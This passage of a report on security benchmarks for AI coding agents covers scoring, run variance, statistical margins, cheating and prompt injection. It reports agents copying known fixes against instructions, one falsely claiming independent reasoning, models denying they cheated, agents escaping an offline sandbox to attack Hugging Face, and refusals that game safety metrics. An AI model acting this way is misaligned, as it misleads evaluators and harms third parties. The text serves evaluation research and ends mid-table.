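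The calculation starts with one coding request and ten rewordings of it. The model answers each version 25 times, and CodeQL checks the answers. For each version y, P is the share of valid programs that are vulnerable. R is an estimate of how likely a user is to phrase the request that way, based on how predictable a reference model finds the wording. C is the typical severity of that type of weakness, calculated from CVEs published in 2025. With N rewordings, the score is:

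$$\text{PE} = \max\left(0,\ \log_2\left[\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{y} 2^{C_y}\cdot P_y\cdot R_y\right]\right)$$

Suppose a weakness has a severity of 8 and R is 1 for every wording. If the model always produces the weakness, Prompt Exposure is 8. The score falls to 7 if the model produces it half the time, and to 6 if it does so a quarter of the time. Each halving of the likelihood lowers the score by one point, so a severe weakness keeps a high score even when it is fairly uncommon.

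The test includes rewordings because small changes in wording can have large effects. CodeLlama 34B received two nearly identical requests for the same small web application. All 25 programs were vulnerable with one wording, and none were vulnerable with the other.

A second formula combines the scores for all requests into one Model Exposure score, where higher is worse. In a test of seven models on 17 requests, this score reversed part of the ranking based on how often each model's programs were vulnerable. CodeLlama 70B's programs were vulnerable most often, 32% of the time, but it had the best score, 3.9. Its flaws were often cross-site scripting, the least severe weakness in the test. CodeLlama 34B's programs were vulnerable 24% of the time, and it had the worst score, 4.9.

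The evidence for first place is weak, however. Two other models scored 4.0. One request contributes about half of the total from which CodeLlama 70B's score is calculated, and all seven models did almost equally badly on it. Vallez and colleagues acknowledge that using a single severity for a whole type of weakness is crude, since vulnerabilities of the same type can differ greatly. They also did not test whether the programs worked as requested.

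### Why identical runs give different scores

All of these calculations give an exact number for one run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much that number changes when the run is repeated under the same conditions. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent resolves an issue reported in a real software project. It tested three open models in two harnesses with two settings for randomness. Each of the 12 configurations attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

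For each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview in one harness, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. Setting the randomness to zero didn't remove the variation. At that setting, the model should always choose the most likely next token, but small rounding differences in the calculations can still change which token that is.

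One changed token can lead to a different solution. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check Django's source code. The first run searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

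That experiment measured only whether the code worked. Compagna provides a little evidence about security from one configuration that attempted 20 tasks ten times each, with the tasks chosen to include easy, hard and borderline cases. Across runs, the functional pass rate ranged from 85% to 100%, and the joint pass rate from 25% to 35%, or five to seven secure solutions. Results varied between runs on only six tasks. Three tasks marked as unsolvable after a single earlier run succeeded in 53% of the new runs on average, while two marked as securely solved passed the security tests in only 60%.

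Compagna recommends treating a benchmark score as uncertain by at least two to three points in either direction. Across repeated runs on 20 tasks, the joint pass rate had a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically fall from their average) of 3.4 points. Averaging over more tasks reduces this variation. If the 20 tasks were typical, the standard deviation on all 179 would be about 1.1 points, and 95% of scores would fall within about 2.2 points of the average. The recommendation is therefore reasonable for variation between runs, but it doesn't cover uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

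Compagna's rerun of four SusVibes configurations also shows this variation. The table converts the pass rates into numbers of solutions out of 200 tasks.

| Configuration | Working, original study | Working, rerun | Working and secure, original study | Working and secure, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 88 | 88 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 36 | 9 | 10 |
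| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 122 | 110 | 21 | 15 |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 38 | 14 | 9 |

Compagna attributes the differences mainly to chance, because they are no larger than those that Bjarnason and colleagues observed. That is plausible, especially since scores vary more with 200 tasks than with 500. But SWE-agent's two joint pass rates fell by six and five tasks, while Claude Code's two rose by one task each. The two teams may have run SWE-agent slightly differently, and four comparisons are too few to rule that out. Even a three-point change matters when scores are this low, since SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 lost six of its 21 secure solutions.

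### Succeeding once or every time

When results vary between attempts, an evaluator can ask how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, or how often all of them do. Bjarnason and colleagues report both. If an agent solves a task in c of m attempts, the chances for k attempts picked at random from those m are:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

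The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. If an agent solves a task in six of ten attempts, two of those attempts picked at random include at least one success 87% of the time, but both succeed 33% of the time. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench tasks in a single attempt on average. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time.

For security, the chance that every attempt succeeds is often more relevant than the chance that at least one does. A developer can usually tell which of five programs works, but can't easily tell which is secure. The chance of at least one success is useful only to someone who can reliably identify the secure program.

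Repeated attempts also complicate claims that different tools have different strengths. In LSCBench, at least one of the six models secured 44.0% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. Wu and colleagues conclude that a group of models would cover more than any one of them. Compagna draws a similar conclusion from the April leaderboard, where 22 tasks were each secured by only one of the 13 combinations. But part of the benefit of combining models may come from the extra attempts, since six models make six attempts in total. DeepSWE-preview gained 18.5 points by making five attempts instead of one. A fair comparison would give the best model the same number of attempts as the group.

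### How many runs a comparison needs

To find out whether one tool really scores higher than another on a set of tasks, an evaluator can run both several times and compare the averages. Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of runs that each tool needs:

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here Δ is the difference the evaluator wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores between runs. The two z values set the acceptable risk of error, with 1.96 for a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With the median standard deviation in their experiment, 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8 runs, rounded up to nine. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

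| Difference to detect | Runs per tool, lowest variation (0.7 points) | Median variation (1.5 points) | Highest variation (1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers apply to a benchmark with 500 tasks. If results for each task varied as much on a benchmark with 179 tasks, the standard deviation would be about 2.5 points, and detecting a two-point difference would take about 25 runs per tool. Using Compagna's estimate for the joint pass rate instead would reduce that to six runs. Because the required number of runs depends so heavily on the variation, evaluators need to measure that variation for their own tools and tasks.

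Variation between runs is a harder problem for a company that tests agents on a single task of its own, because it cannot average over many tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, with six pairings of agent and model run 52 times each. The results of a typical pairing varied more between runs than the six pairings' averages differed from one another. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

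The task was unrelated to security and the score was a continuous measure of quality, so those numbers do not apply directly to security tests. But they show how easily a company could choose the weaker agent after a short trial.

### Uncertainty from the choice of tasks

More runs give a better estimate of how a tool performs on one set of tasks. They don't show how it would perform on different ones. A common way to estimate that uncertainty is to treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger collection of similar tasks. For a pass rate p on N tasks, the 95% margin of error is then:

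$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Codex with GPT-5.4 had a joint pass rate of 17.3% in April, with a margin of about 5.5 points in either direction. Because each task was attempted once, this margin already includes the variation between runs. Averaging repeated runs reduces only that part of the margin. DeepSWE-preview, for example, averaged 34.4% on 500 tasks, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A single run has a margin of about 4.2 points, averaging ten runs reduces it to about 3.1, and even an unlimited number of runs would leave it at about 3.

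The margin for the difference between two tools' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. In April, Codex came first with 31 secure solutions, and Cursor with Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 24, or 13.4%. The difference is 3.9 points with a margin of about 7.5, so the true difference could plausibly range from 11 points in Codex's favour to almost four in Cursor's. Codex's lead over Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 is more convincing because the difference, 9.5 points, is larger than its margin of 6.8.

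The same calculation weakens a conclusion that Haynes draws from the September results. The secure shares of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra differed by only 1.4 points, and Haynes takes this as a sign that the limit lies more in the problem than in either model. But with 156 and 147 working solutions, the margin of error for that difference is about 11 points, so the two models could differ considerably and still produce such similar figures by chance.

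None of these margins accounts for the bias from basing tasks on past vulnerabilities, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove it.

### Comparing tools on the same tasks

The margin of 7.5 points treats the two tools as if each had attempted its own sample of tasks. In fact they attempted the same 179, and a task that is hard for one tool is often hard for the other. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking only at the tasks where one tool succeeded and the other failed. If the first tool alone solved b tasks and the second alone solved c, the difference in pass rates is (b − c) / N, and its 95% margin is:

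$$\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

The margin of error shrinks as the tools share more successes. Compagna reports that Codex with GPT-5.4 secured eight tasks that no other combination did, and Cursor with Gemini 3.1 Pro secured four. The two can therefore have shared at most 20 successes, which leaves at least 11 tasks that Codex secured and Cursor did not, and at least four that Cursor secured and Codex did not. If they shared all 20, the margin would be 4.2 points, still larger than the 3.9-point difference between their scores, so even a paired comparison would not establish that Codex was better.

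These formulas also assume that results on different tasks are independent. LSCBench's results are not, because its 450 tasks consist of 150 vulnerabilities, each tested at three code sizes. A model that avoids a vulnerability in a single function is more likely to avoid it in a whole file.

Each vulnerability appears in three sizes, and the results for those sizes are related. Claude Fable 5 produced secure solutions in all three sizes for 18 vulnerabilities, which account for 54 of its 113 secure solutions. Treating each vulnerability as one unit, with a result between zero and three, gives its joint pass rate of 25.1% a margin of error of 5.1 to 6.1 points, depending on how the other 59 secure solutions were spread across vulnerabilities. Treating all 450 tasks as independent would give a margin of 4.0 points. The 450 tasks are therefore about as informative as 200 to 280 independent ones.

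Other benchmarks have similar groups. BaxBench repeats each of its 28 applications in 14 frameworks, and the 179 SusVibes tasks come from 101 projects, so tasks from the same project may be related.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend basing scores on several runs, calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs, and reporting both how often an agent succeeds in at least one run and how often it succeeds in all of them. This is advice from researchers, not an official standard. It does not include reporting each tool's result on every task. A paired comparison requires those results, so it can't be done from a leaderboard that gives only percentages.

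## Stopping agents from copying known fixes

All these scores are valid only if the agent worked out its own solution. But when a task comes from a public vulnerability, a fix already exists, and an agent that finds it can pass both sets of tests without making any security decisions of its own.

An agent can get the known fix in several ways. A repository usually includes its history, which may contain the fixed version. An agent with a network connection can download that version from the project's public page. The test machine may also have a fixed copy left on it, for instance because another tool installed it. Taking the fix from any of these places is called retrieval. It happens during the test, so an evaluator can block it or find it in the agent's record. A model may also have seen the fix in its training data and reproduce it from memory, which is called recall and involves no visible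 action.

### What copying did to SusVibes scores

Compagna discovered that agents were copying known fixes when newer models scored far above anything in the original SusVibes study. Each task came with the project's full history, including the fix, and agents routinely looked at it despite being told not to. In a task from requests-kerberos, a Python library for logging in to network services, three commands were enough to recover four missing functions and the security fix.

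SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 recovered existing fixes in 163 of the 200 tasks. Its functional pass rate was 77.0% and its joint pass rate 64.0%. When Compagna counted the copied solutions as failures, the rates fell to 12.5% and 1.5%.

In terms of tasks, the correction removed 129 working solutions, of which 125 were secure. Only three of the 25 remaining working solutions were secure. Code copied from a fixed version usually works and is secure, so copying hides the gap between working and secure code that the benchmark is meant to measure.

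Compagna calls this a 42-fold distortion, but the agent might have solved some of the 163 tasks without copying if it had not found the answers. It secured three of the other 37, or 8%, but those tasks may not be typical, since an agent might look for an answer mainly when a task is hard. Repeating the test with better safeguards gives a fairer estimate. Claude Code with the same model had a joint pass rate of 45.5% at first and 8.4% in a later run with stricter rules, which suggests that copying had inflated the score about fivefold.

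The SusVibes researchers' public leaderboard had the same problem. Compagna checked the three entries with the highest joint pass rates, all using OpenHands. The table gives their functional and joint pass rates in percent. The last column leaves out the copied attempts instead of counting them as failures.

| Model | Published rates | Copied attempts (of 200) | Corrected rates | Joint pass rate without copied attempts |
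|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 61.5 / 48.0 | 142 | 9.5 / 1.5 | 5.2 |
| GLM-5 | 71.0 / 40.5 | 93 | 33.5 / 5.5 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.0 / 36.5 | 99 | 27.5 / 5.0 | 9.9 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from first place to last. The correction lowered its rate the most because it copied the most, but it also comes last in the final column. That column is based on only 3, 11 and 10 secure solutions, too few to rank the models with any confidence.

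A benchmark that works with one model can fail with the next. Superconductor, a software vendor, had rarely seen copying in its tests until it tried Grok 4.5, which showed signs of copying in 20 of 30 attempts. In one case, the agent found the finished feature in the project's records and copied it.

### Blocking access to the answer

The simplest countermeasure is a clearer rule. Compagna replaced SusVibes' one-line restriction with a list of forbidden sources and a warning that an automatic check would fail any copied solution. Detected copying then dropped sharply, but the models and other safeguards were also changing, so the rule may not be the only cause.

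*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a controlled experiment done for the security company Dreadnode, gives better evidence of what rules can do. It tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure. Four models cheated more often with an instruction against it, but each had only 23 attempts per prompt version, so chance could explain some of those increases.

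Cleaning the workspace is more reliable because it removes the answer, but it's easy to overlook a copy. Compagna hid the project history and intercepted requests to read it, but some agents downloaded the code from GitHub instead. In a task from Vyper, a programming language for blockchain applications, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a solution byte-for-byte identical to the reference fix. This configuration did so in four of the 200 tasks (2%), compared with 28.5% for Cursor with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

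Compagna later found that an agent could copy a fix without using the history or the web. In a task from Mako, a Python library for page templates, a testing tool had left an installed copy of the fixed library in the project folder. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 copied the missing function from that copy character for character, including a comment that cited an issue number. The agent wrote that the installed copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", but the record of its work contains no earlier draft.

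Wu and colleagues cleaned LSCBench's workspaces more thoroughly. Besides the history, they removed compiled versions of the project, installed copies of its Python modules, and download caches that might hold the original package. They kept the other libraries the project needs. Deleting too much could break the project, so after cleaning each workspace they confirmed that the vulnerable and fixed versions still gave the expected test results.

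Wu and colleagues also had to make sure that nobody could restore the deleted files. Test machines start from software images made of layers, and a file deleted in one layer can survive in an earlier one, so they merged the layers before releasing the tasks. Even so, a fix can remain somewhere nobody thought to look, such as in a copy of the project's code inside another library.

Cutting off network access stops agents from finding known fixes on the web, but it also stops them from reading current documentation, which many users would allow. The isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the agents were looking for ways to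 deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

### Tests that reward the words of a fix

Hiding the fix does not help if a security test only looks for the fix's wording. Wu and colleagues found this weakness in many tests from CVE-Factory, the collection that supplied their public vulnerabilities. Some tests searched the source code for a keyword or an error message. In one case, adding a comment to the vulnerable program was enough to pass. An agent that remembered a few words of the fix could therefore have passed while leaving the code open to attack.

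The researchers replaced those tests with attacks on the running program. To check the new tests, they made a fake solution by pasting every line that the reference fix adds into the vulnerable code as comments, which the computer ignores. The program behaved exactly as before, so it had to fail the security tests. If it passed, they dropped the task.

This control shows that a test responds to more than the text of the fix. It can't detect copying, because an agent that copies the fix as working code removes the vulnerability and should pass the test.

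### Finding copied solutions afterwards

No barrier stops all copying, so Compagna also checks for it after each run. A program searches the agent's record for signs that the agent read the history or downloaded a fix, and measures how closely the solution resembles the reference fix. It also flags solutions that pass the infeasible security tests, which usually require the exact wording of the original error message. A language model then reviews the record and both versions of the code, and only the cases it confirms count as copying.

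Each of these signals can miss copying. A search of the record finds only the methods that its designers anticipated, and the original search didn't look for installed copies like the one in the Mako task. Comparison with the fix can miss a copy that the agent has reworded. The infeasible tests cover only 21 of the 200 tasks.

The same signals can lead to false accusations. There may be only one obvious way to write a missing length check, so two programmers could write the same line independently. An agent might match an expected error message because similar messages appear elsewhere in the project, or open an installed library to learn how to call it without copying anything. Compagna's second review is meant to clear such cases. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, it confirmed 142 of the 148 suspected cases of copying, but Compagna gives no error rate for the reviewing model, so it is unclear how many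 of those verdicts were wrong. A false accusation lowers the score because the solution counts as a failure.

Evaluators need to read an agent's record, because asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

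Reading every record by hand takes too long, and checking only a few can miss rare cases. NIST, the US standards institute, therefore recommends using AI tools to help review the records. In its own study of past evaluations, people checked every successful case of cheating that its AI tool flagged. This guards against false accusations, but NIST warns that the tool may still have missed some cases.

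Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark for agents that work through a command line, requires participants to submit the full record of every successful attempt. An AI judge checks these records for copied solutions, and participants can challenge its verdict. The organizers also promised to publish the judge so that participants could run it before submitting.

Terminal-Bench treats cheating by an agent differently from cheating by the people who submit it. When one agent downloaded solutions from the internet, the organizers scored those attempts as zero. They removed another entry because its developers had hidden encrypted solutions in the agent's program. Reviewing only the agent's actions might not reveal answers built in before the test.

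### When the model remembers the code

Recall became the main problem after Compagna made retrieval harder. In the June 2026 review of the leaderboard, recall accounted for 137 of the 182 confirmed cases of copying, and leftover files accounted for six. Most of the rest involved the project history or the web.

The review looked for details that an agent was very unlikely to invent. In a task from Plone, a system for managing websites, the model's solution contained the same security comments as the original fix, although neither the request nor the supplied code included them. Other solutions reproduced comments hundreds of characters long, typing errors, or CVE numbers that the agent had never received. An agent could copy a short fix from memory without reproducing any such details, so the review probably missed some cases.

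Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 had 28 confirmed cases of copying, counting all kinds. Its joint pass rate fell from 23.5% to 14.5% after the review, though corrected scoring of the security tests also contributed.

Whether recall should count as cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. All of a model's security knowledge comes from training, including the general lesson that a program should not build arbitrary objects from an uploaded file. Compagna objects only when the model reproduces a particular fix without any sign of having worked it out, and accepts that using remembered code can be reasonable in ordinary work. A developer working on Plone might benefit from a model that remembers Plone's fixes, but a company with private code gains little from it.

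It is also unclear whether a model can obey an instruction not to remember something. Compagna and the SusVibes researchers are considering changing a project's names, comments and code layout so that models no longer recognize it. These changes would have to preserve the vulnerability and the tests, and a model might still recognize the underlying code. New or private tasks avoid the problem more directly, as long as they stay out of later training data.

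Recall can also lower a security score, because a model may remember the version with the flaw. LSCBench's security experts saw this when they reviewed 120 failed attempts, 20 from each model. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's vulnerable code from memory, and sometimes replaced a strict check with a weaker one. Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies. In the libheif task, GPT-5.6-Sol was the only model to omit the check for an empty list, and its code had the same structure as the original vulnerable version.

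The agents had no network connection and no project history, so the code most likely came from memory. A vulnerability can remain in a project for years before anyone fixes it, which may be why models sometimes memorize the flawed version instead of the fixed one. The experts reviewed only failures, so their finding shows that recall can do harm but not how often it helps a model produce the secure version.

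LSCBench's 35 Java vulnerabilities allow a rough check for recall, because they come from companies' own code and the fixes are less likely to be in models' training data. Across all six models, the joint pass rate was 17.8% on these tasks and about 22% on those from public projects, which would fit recall helping slightly overall. But Claude Fable 5 scored higher on the private tasks, at about 34% against 22% on the public ones. The two groups also differ in language and types of weakness, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memory.

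### How common cheating is elsewhere

Agents have also copied answers on benchmarks other than SusVibes. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (Stein et al., 2026) documented cheating on nine major benchmarks, according to Compagna, and thousands of cases in at least 28 submissions, according to Superconductor. In some cases, agents searched a project's history or looked up public answers, as they had in SusVibes.

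Those totals don't give the probability that a particular agent will cheat, and measured rates vary widely. Kouremetis cites two earlier audits. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the records from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Stein and colleagues found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. In Kouremetis's own experiment, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating when the instructions didn't forbid it. Without the cheated passes, the average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1%. The studies used different models and ways of counting, so they don't show that cheating has become a hundred times more common.

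Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares 20 models under the same conditions. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so they don't end up in training data. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

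| Model | Share of attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among nearby models is uncertain, but the gap between it and the last two models is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

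An evaluator can't use these rates to correct a security score, because only a few of the scenarios may resemble a search for a known fix. The rates can also differ greatly between settings, even for one model on one benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 copied fixes in 163 of 200 tasks in SWE-agent, while Compagna's June review confirmed no cases of copying by the same model in Cursor.

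## Testing whether the tool can be turned against its user

Even an agent that works out its own solutions and writes secure code can harm the person using it. It reads text written by strangers, installs packages and runs commands, often with access to passwords and keys. A leaked password or a malicious package can do damage immediately, even if the code never reaches a customer. Testing the finished code would not reveal that damage.

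An evaluator therefore has three more questions to answer. Does the agent take insecure actions during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking it? Can hostile text redirect it towards an attacker's goal? Can the stored instructions it loads at the start of every session make the code it writes later less secure?

### Insecure actions during ordinary work

*When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025) looked for insecure actions in runs without an attacker. The three Microsoft researchers ran OpenHands with five models on SetupBench, a set of 93 tasks such as installing a project's dependencies or configuring a database. Each run took place in an isolated container and lasted at most 100 rounds. The agent had no security instructions beyond its default prompt.

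GPT-4o then classified every step as secure or insecure, based on the task, the agent's stated reasoning and the action itself.

| Model | Steps | Insecure steps | Runs | Runs with an insecure step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,784 | 34 (1.9%) | 93 | 15 (16.1%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,342 | 21 (0.9%) | 92 | 16 (17.4%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,236 | 38 (3.1%) | 85 | 17 (20.0%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3,185 | 62 (1.9%) | 92 | 21 (22.8%) |
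| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3,915 | 73 (1.9%) | 93 | 25 (26.9%) |

Fewer than 2% of all steps were insecure, but about 21% of runs contained at least one insecure step. Most of these steps exposed sensitive information, for example by writing a password into a script. In others, the agent gave every user of the machine full access to a file, ran a downloaded script without verifying it, or turned off a protection such as database authentication.

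The models' ranking depends on whether insecure behavior is counted by run or by step. Claude 4 Sonnet had the most insecure runs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest share of insecure steps. Claude 4 Sonnet took about 42 steps per run and GPT-4o took 19, so it had more than twice as many opportunities to do something insecure. Claude 4 Sonnet also completed the most tasks, and GPT-4o the fewest. The 11-point gap between the two models' shares of insecure runs is slightly smaller than its margin of error, about 12 points.

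To check the classifier, experts labelled 500 steps by hand and found 18 insecure ones. The classifier caught 11 of them and raised no false alarms. Its reported accuracy was 98.6%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 96.4%. The researchers refined its instructions on the same 500 steps, so it may do worse on new ones. If it missed the same share of insecure steps overall, about 3% of all steps were insecure. But most of the misses were debatable, since a shortcut that would be dangerous on a live server may be acceptable in a test environment.

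Runs without insecure steps also succeeded more often. With GPT-4.1, 55.3% of them completed the task, compared with 31.2% of the runs that contained an insecure step. This doesn't show that avoiding insecure steps helps an agent succeed, because a difficult task could lead both to failure and to a longer run with more risky workarounds.

Kozak and colleagues also had the agents retry the flagged steps with a warning. An average of 70% of the new steps counted as secure when the warning explained the specific problem, and about 65% did when it was a general security reminder. GPT-4.1 corrected nearly all of its 21 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet about half of its 73. The researchers give no figure for retries without a warning, some of which would probably also have been secure. The same classifier judged the retries. The agents did not continue the task after retrying, so the effect on later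 steps is unknown.

### Hostile text and tampered tools

The model receives the user's request, file contents and command output in the same prompt, so it has to determine which text to treat as instructions. Prompt injection exploits possible mistakes in this step by getting the model to follow instructions in text from an outside source.

*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), an article from the news site anoni.net, describes an instruction file written to make Codex install a malicious package. The file had turned up in a Downloads folder, and the security company Forever Security published its analysis of it on 22 October 2026. The file was ordinary formatted text, but it was dangerous because an agent with permission to install software might read and follow it.

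Repositories give attackers similar openings. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* cites a demonstration on a copy of the system that sorts incoming reports for Cline, another coding agent. Hostile text in a report's title was enough to make the agent run a command.

Other attacks target the tool itself, without needing to persuade the model. According to the anoni.net article, Cursor's extension marketplace carried a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October. An Anthropic employee said that the versions on the company's official channels were unaffected. A month earlier, *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) had reported a flaw shared by Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The flaw let a repository's owner replace a plugin with malicious code even if the user had pinned it to a known version. A model that resisted every prompt injection would not have protected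 its users from either problem, so evaluators also need to examine the harness and its extensions as they would any other software.

### Why a tool that refuses everything can look safe

In a typical prompt injection test, the evaluator gives the agent a legitimate task and puts a hostile instruction where the agent will probably read it. The evaluator then uses automatic checks to determine whether the agent did what the attacker wanted and whether it completed the legitimate task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines the usual measures, which come from AgentDojo, a framework for testing agents that use tools.

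| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's action |
| Utility under attack | Legitimate tasks completed with the hostile text present |
| Baseline utility | Legitimate tasks completed with no attack |
| Success@N | Test cases in which at least one of N attempted attacks succeeds |

An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score if evaluators measure only the attack success rate. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 trials when the evaluators marked the project as untrusted. Its attack success rate fell from 73.3% to zero, but its completion rate for legitimate work also fell from 100% to zero. Four other harnesses kept working in untrusted projects and completed all the legitimate work, but their attack success rate fell only from 75.8% to 50.4%.

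Partial refusal is harder to spot. *CT0* (2026) reports an AgentDojo experiment with agents for banking, travel and office work. A guard that screened the agents' actions reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also reduced the tasks completed with no attack present from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, two attacks succeeded and the agents completed 22 tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), two defences had the same attack success rate of 7.5%, but the agent's utility was 90% with one and 40% with the other.

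Differences in utility also complicate comparisons between coding agents. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), prompt injection succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude Code's utility was 36.7%, compared with 70.0% for Codex, so injections may have succeeded less often against it partly because it got less done.

*CARI* (2026) tests directly for excessive caution by pairing every attack on a coding agent with a harmless request that also arrives through a failing test. An agent that ignores everything in a test's output will resist the attacks but fail the harmless requests. Model developers face a similar trade-off with users' own requests. Anthropic reports that, in cybersecurity tests with Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate requests more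 often.

### Coding agents in poisoned repositories

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a "safe-useful" rate, the share of runs in which the agent completes the task and the attack fails. The joint pass rate is the equivalent measure for vulnerable code.

The researchers hid malicious code in 20 real projects and asked Codex with GPT-5.4 to do ordinary work in them. The code was meant to send a particular file to an attacker, and a server inside the test environment recorded whether the file arrived. Across 1,920 runs, they varied the task, the wording of the request, the agent's additional instructions and the place where they hid the code. The agent could run any command without asking for approval. The table shows the results in percent.

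| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user | Task completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and build the project | 24.9 | 34.9 | 73.4 | 50.0 |
| Run its tests | 45.5 | 9.4 | 68.7 | 34.9 |
| Fix a bug | 8.6 | 1.3 | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| Add a feature | 14.8 | 1.5 | 45.8 | 36.7 |

Attacks succeeded most often when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests. The agent usually read the poisoned file first, but it seems to have treated test files as something to run rather than inspect, unlike installation files. This isn't quite prompt injection, because the malicious code ran when the agent did what the user had asked. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would also have lost the file, but an agent could have avoided this by noticing the code first.

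Bug fixing had the lowest attack success rate, but installation had the highest safe-useful rate because the agent completed far more of those tasks. Very brief requests reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, but they also reduced task completion from 62.3% to 54.7%, so the safe-useful rate hardly changed. In one example, the agent avoided the malicious code only because it ran two test commands instead of six.

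Adding security rules to the agent's instructions increased the share of runs with a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate went from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some warnings came only after the malicious code had run, so an evaluator who counted warnings as successful defences would overstate the agent's security.

The harness made a large difference to how often attacks succeeded. When both harnesses ran GPT-5.4, attacks during test runs succeeded 44.7% of the time in Codex and 13.1% in OpenCode. These figures alone don't show whether OpenCode protected its users better or just ran fewer of the tests. Zhu and colleagues also tested only one type of harm, data theft, and ran each combination of project and settings once.

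### What permissions change

Most users can limit what an agent may do, and *HarnessSecurity-Bench* measures the effect of those limits. Its 23 coding tasks contain hostile material in places such as project files, tool descriptions and the agent's memory. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (not the team behind *Beyond the Payload*) tested six harnesses, all with the model GLM-5.2. They ran each task ten times per setting, or 2,500 trials in total. Separate checks outside the agent's environment measured the attack and the legitimate work.

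The table shows the percentage of checks that succeeded without and with each protection, pooled over the harnesses that allowed both settings. The hostile material was also present during the legitimate work.

| Protection | Attack, without → with | Legitimate work, without → with |
|---|---|---|
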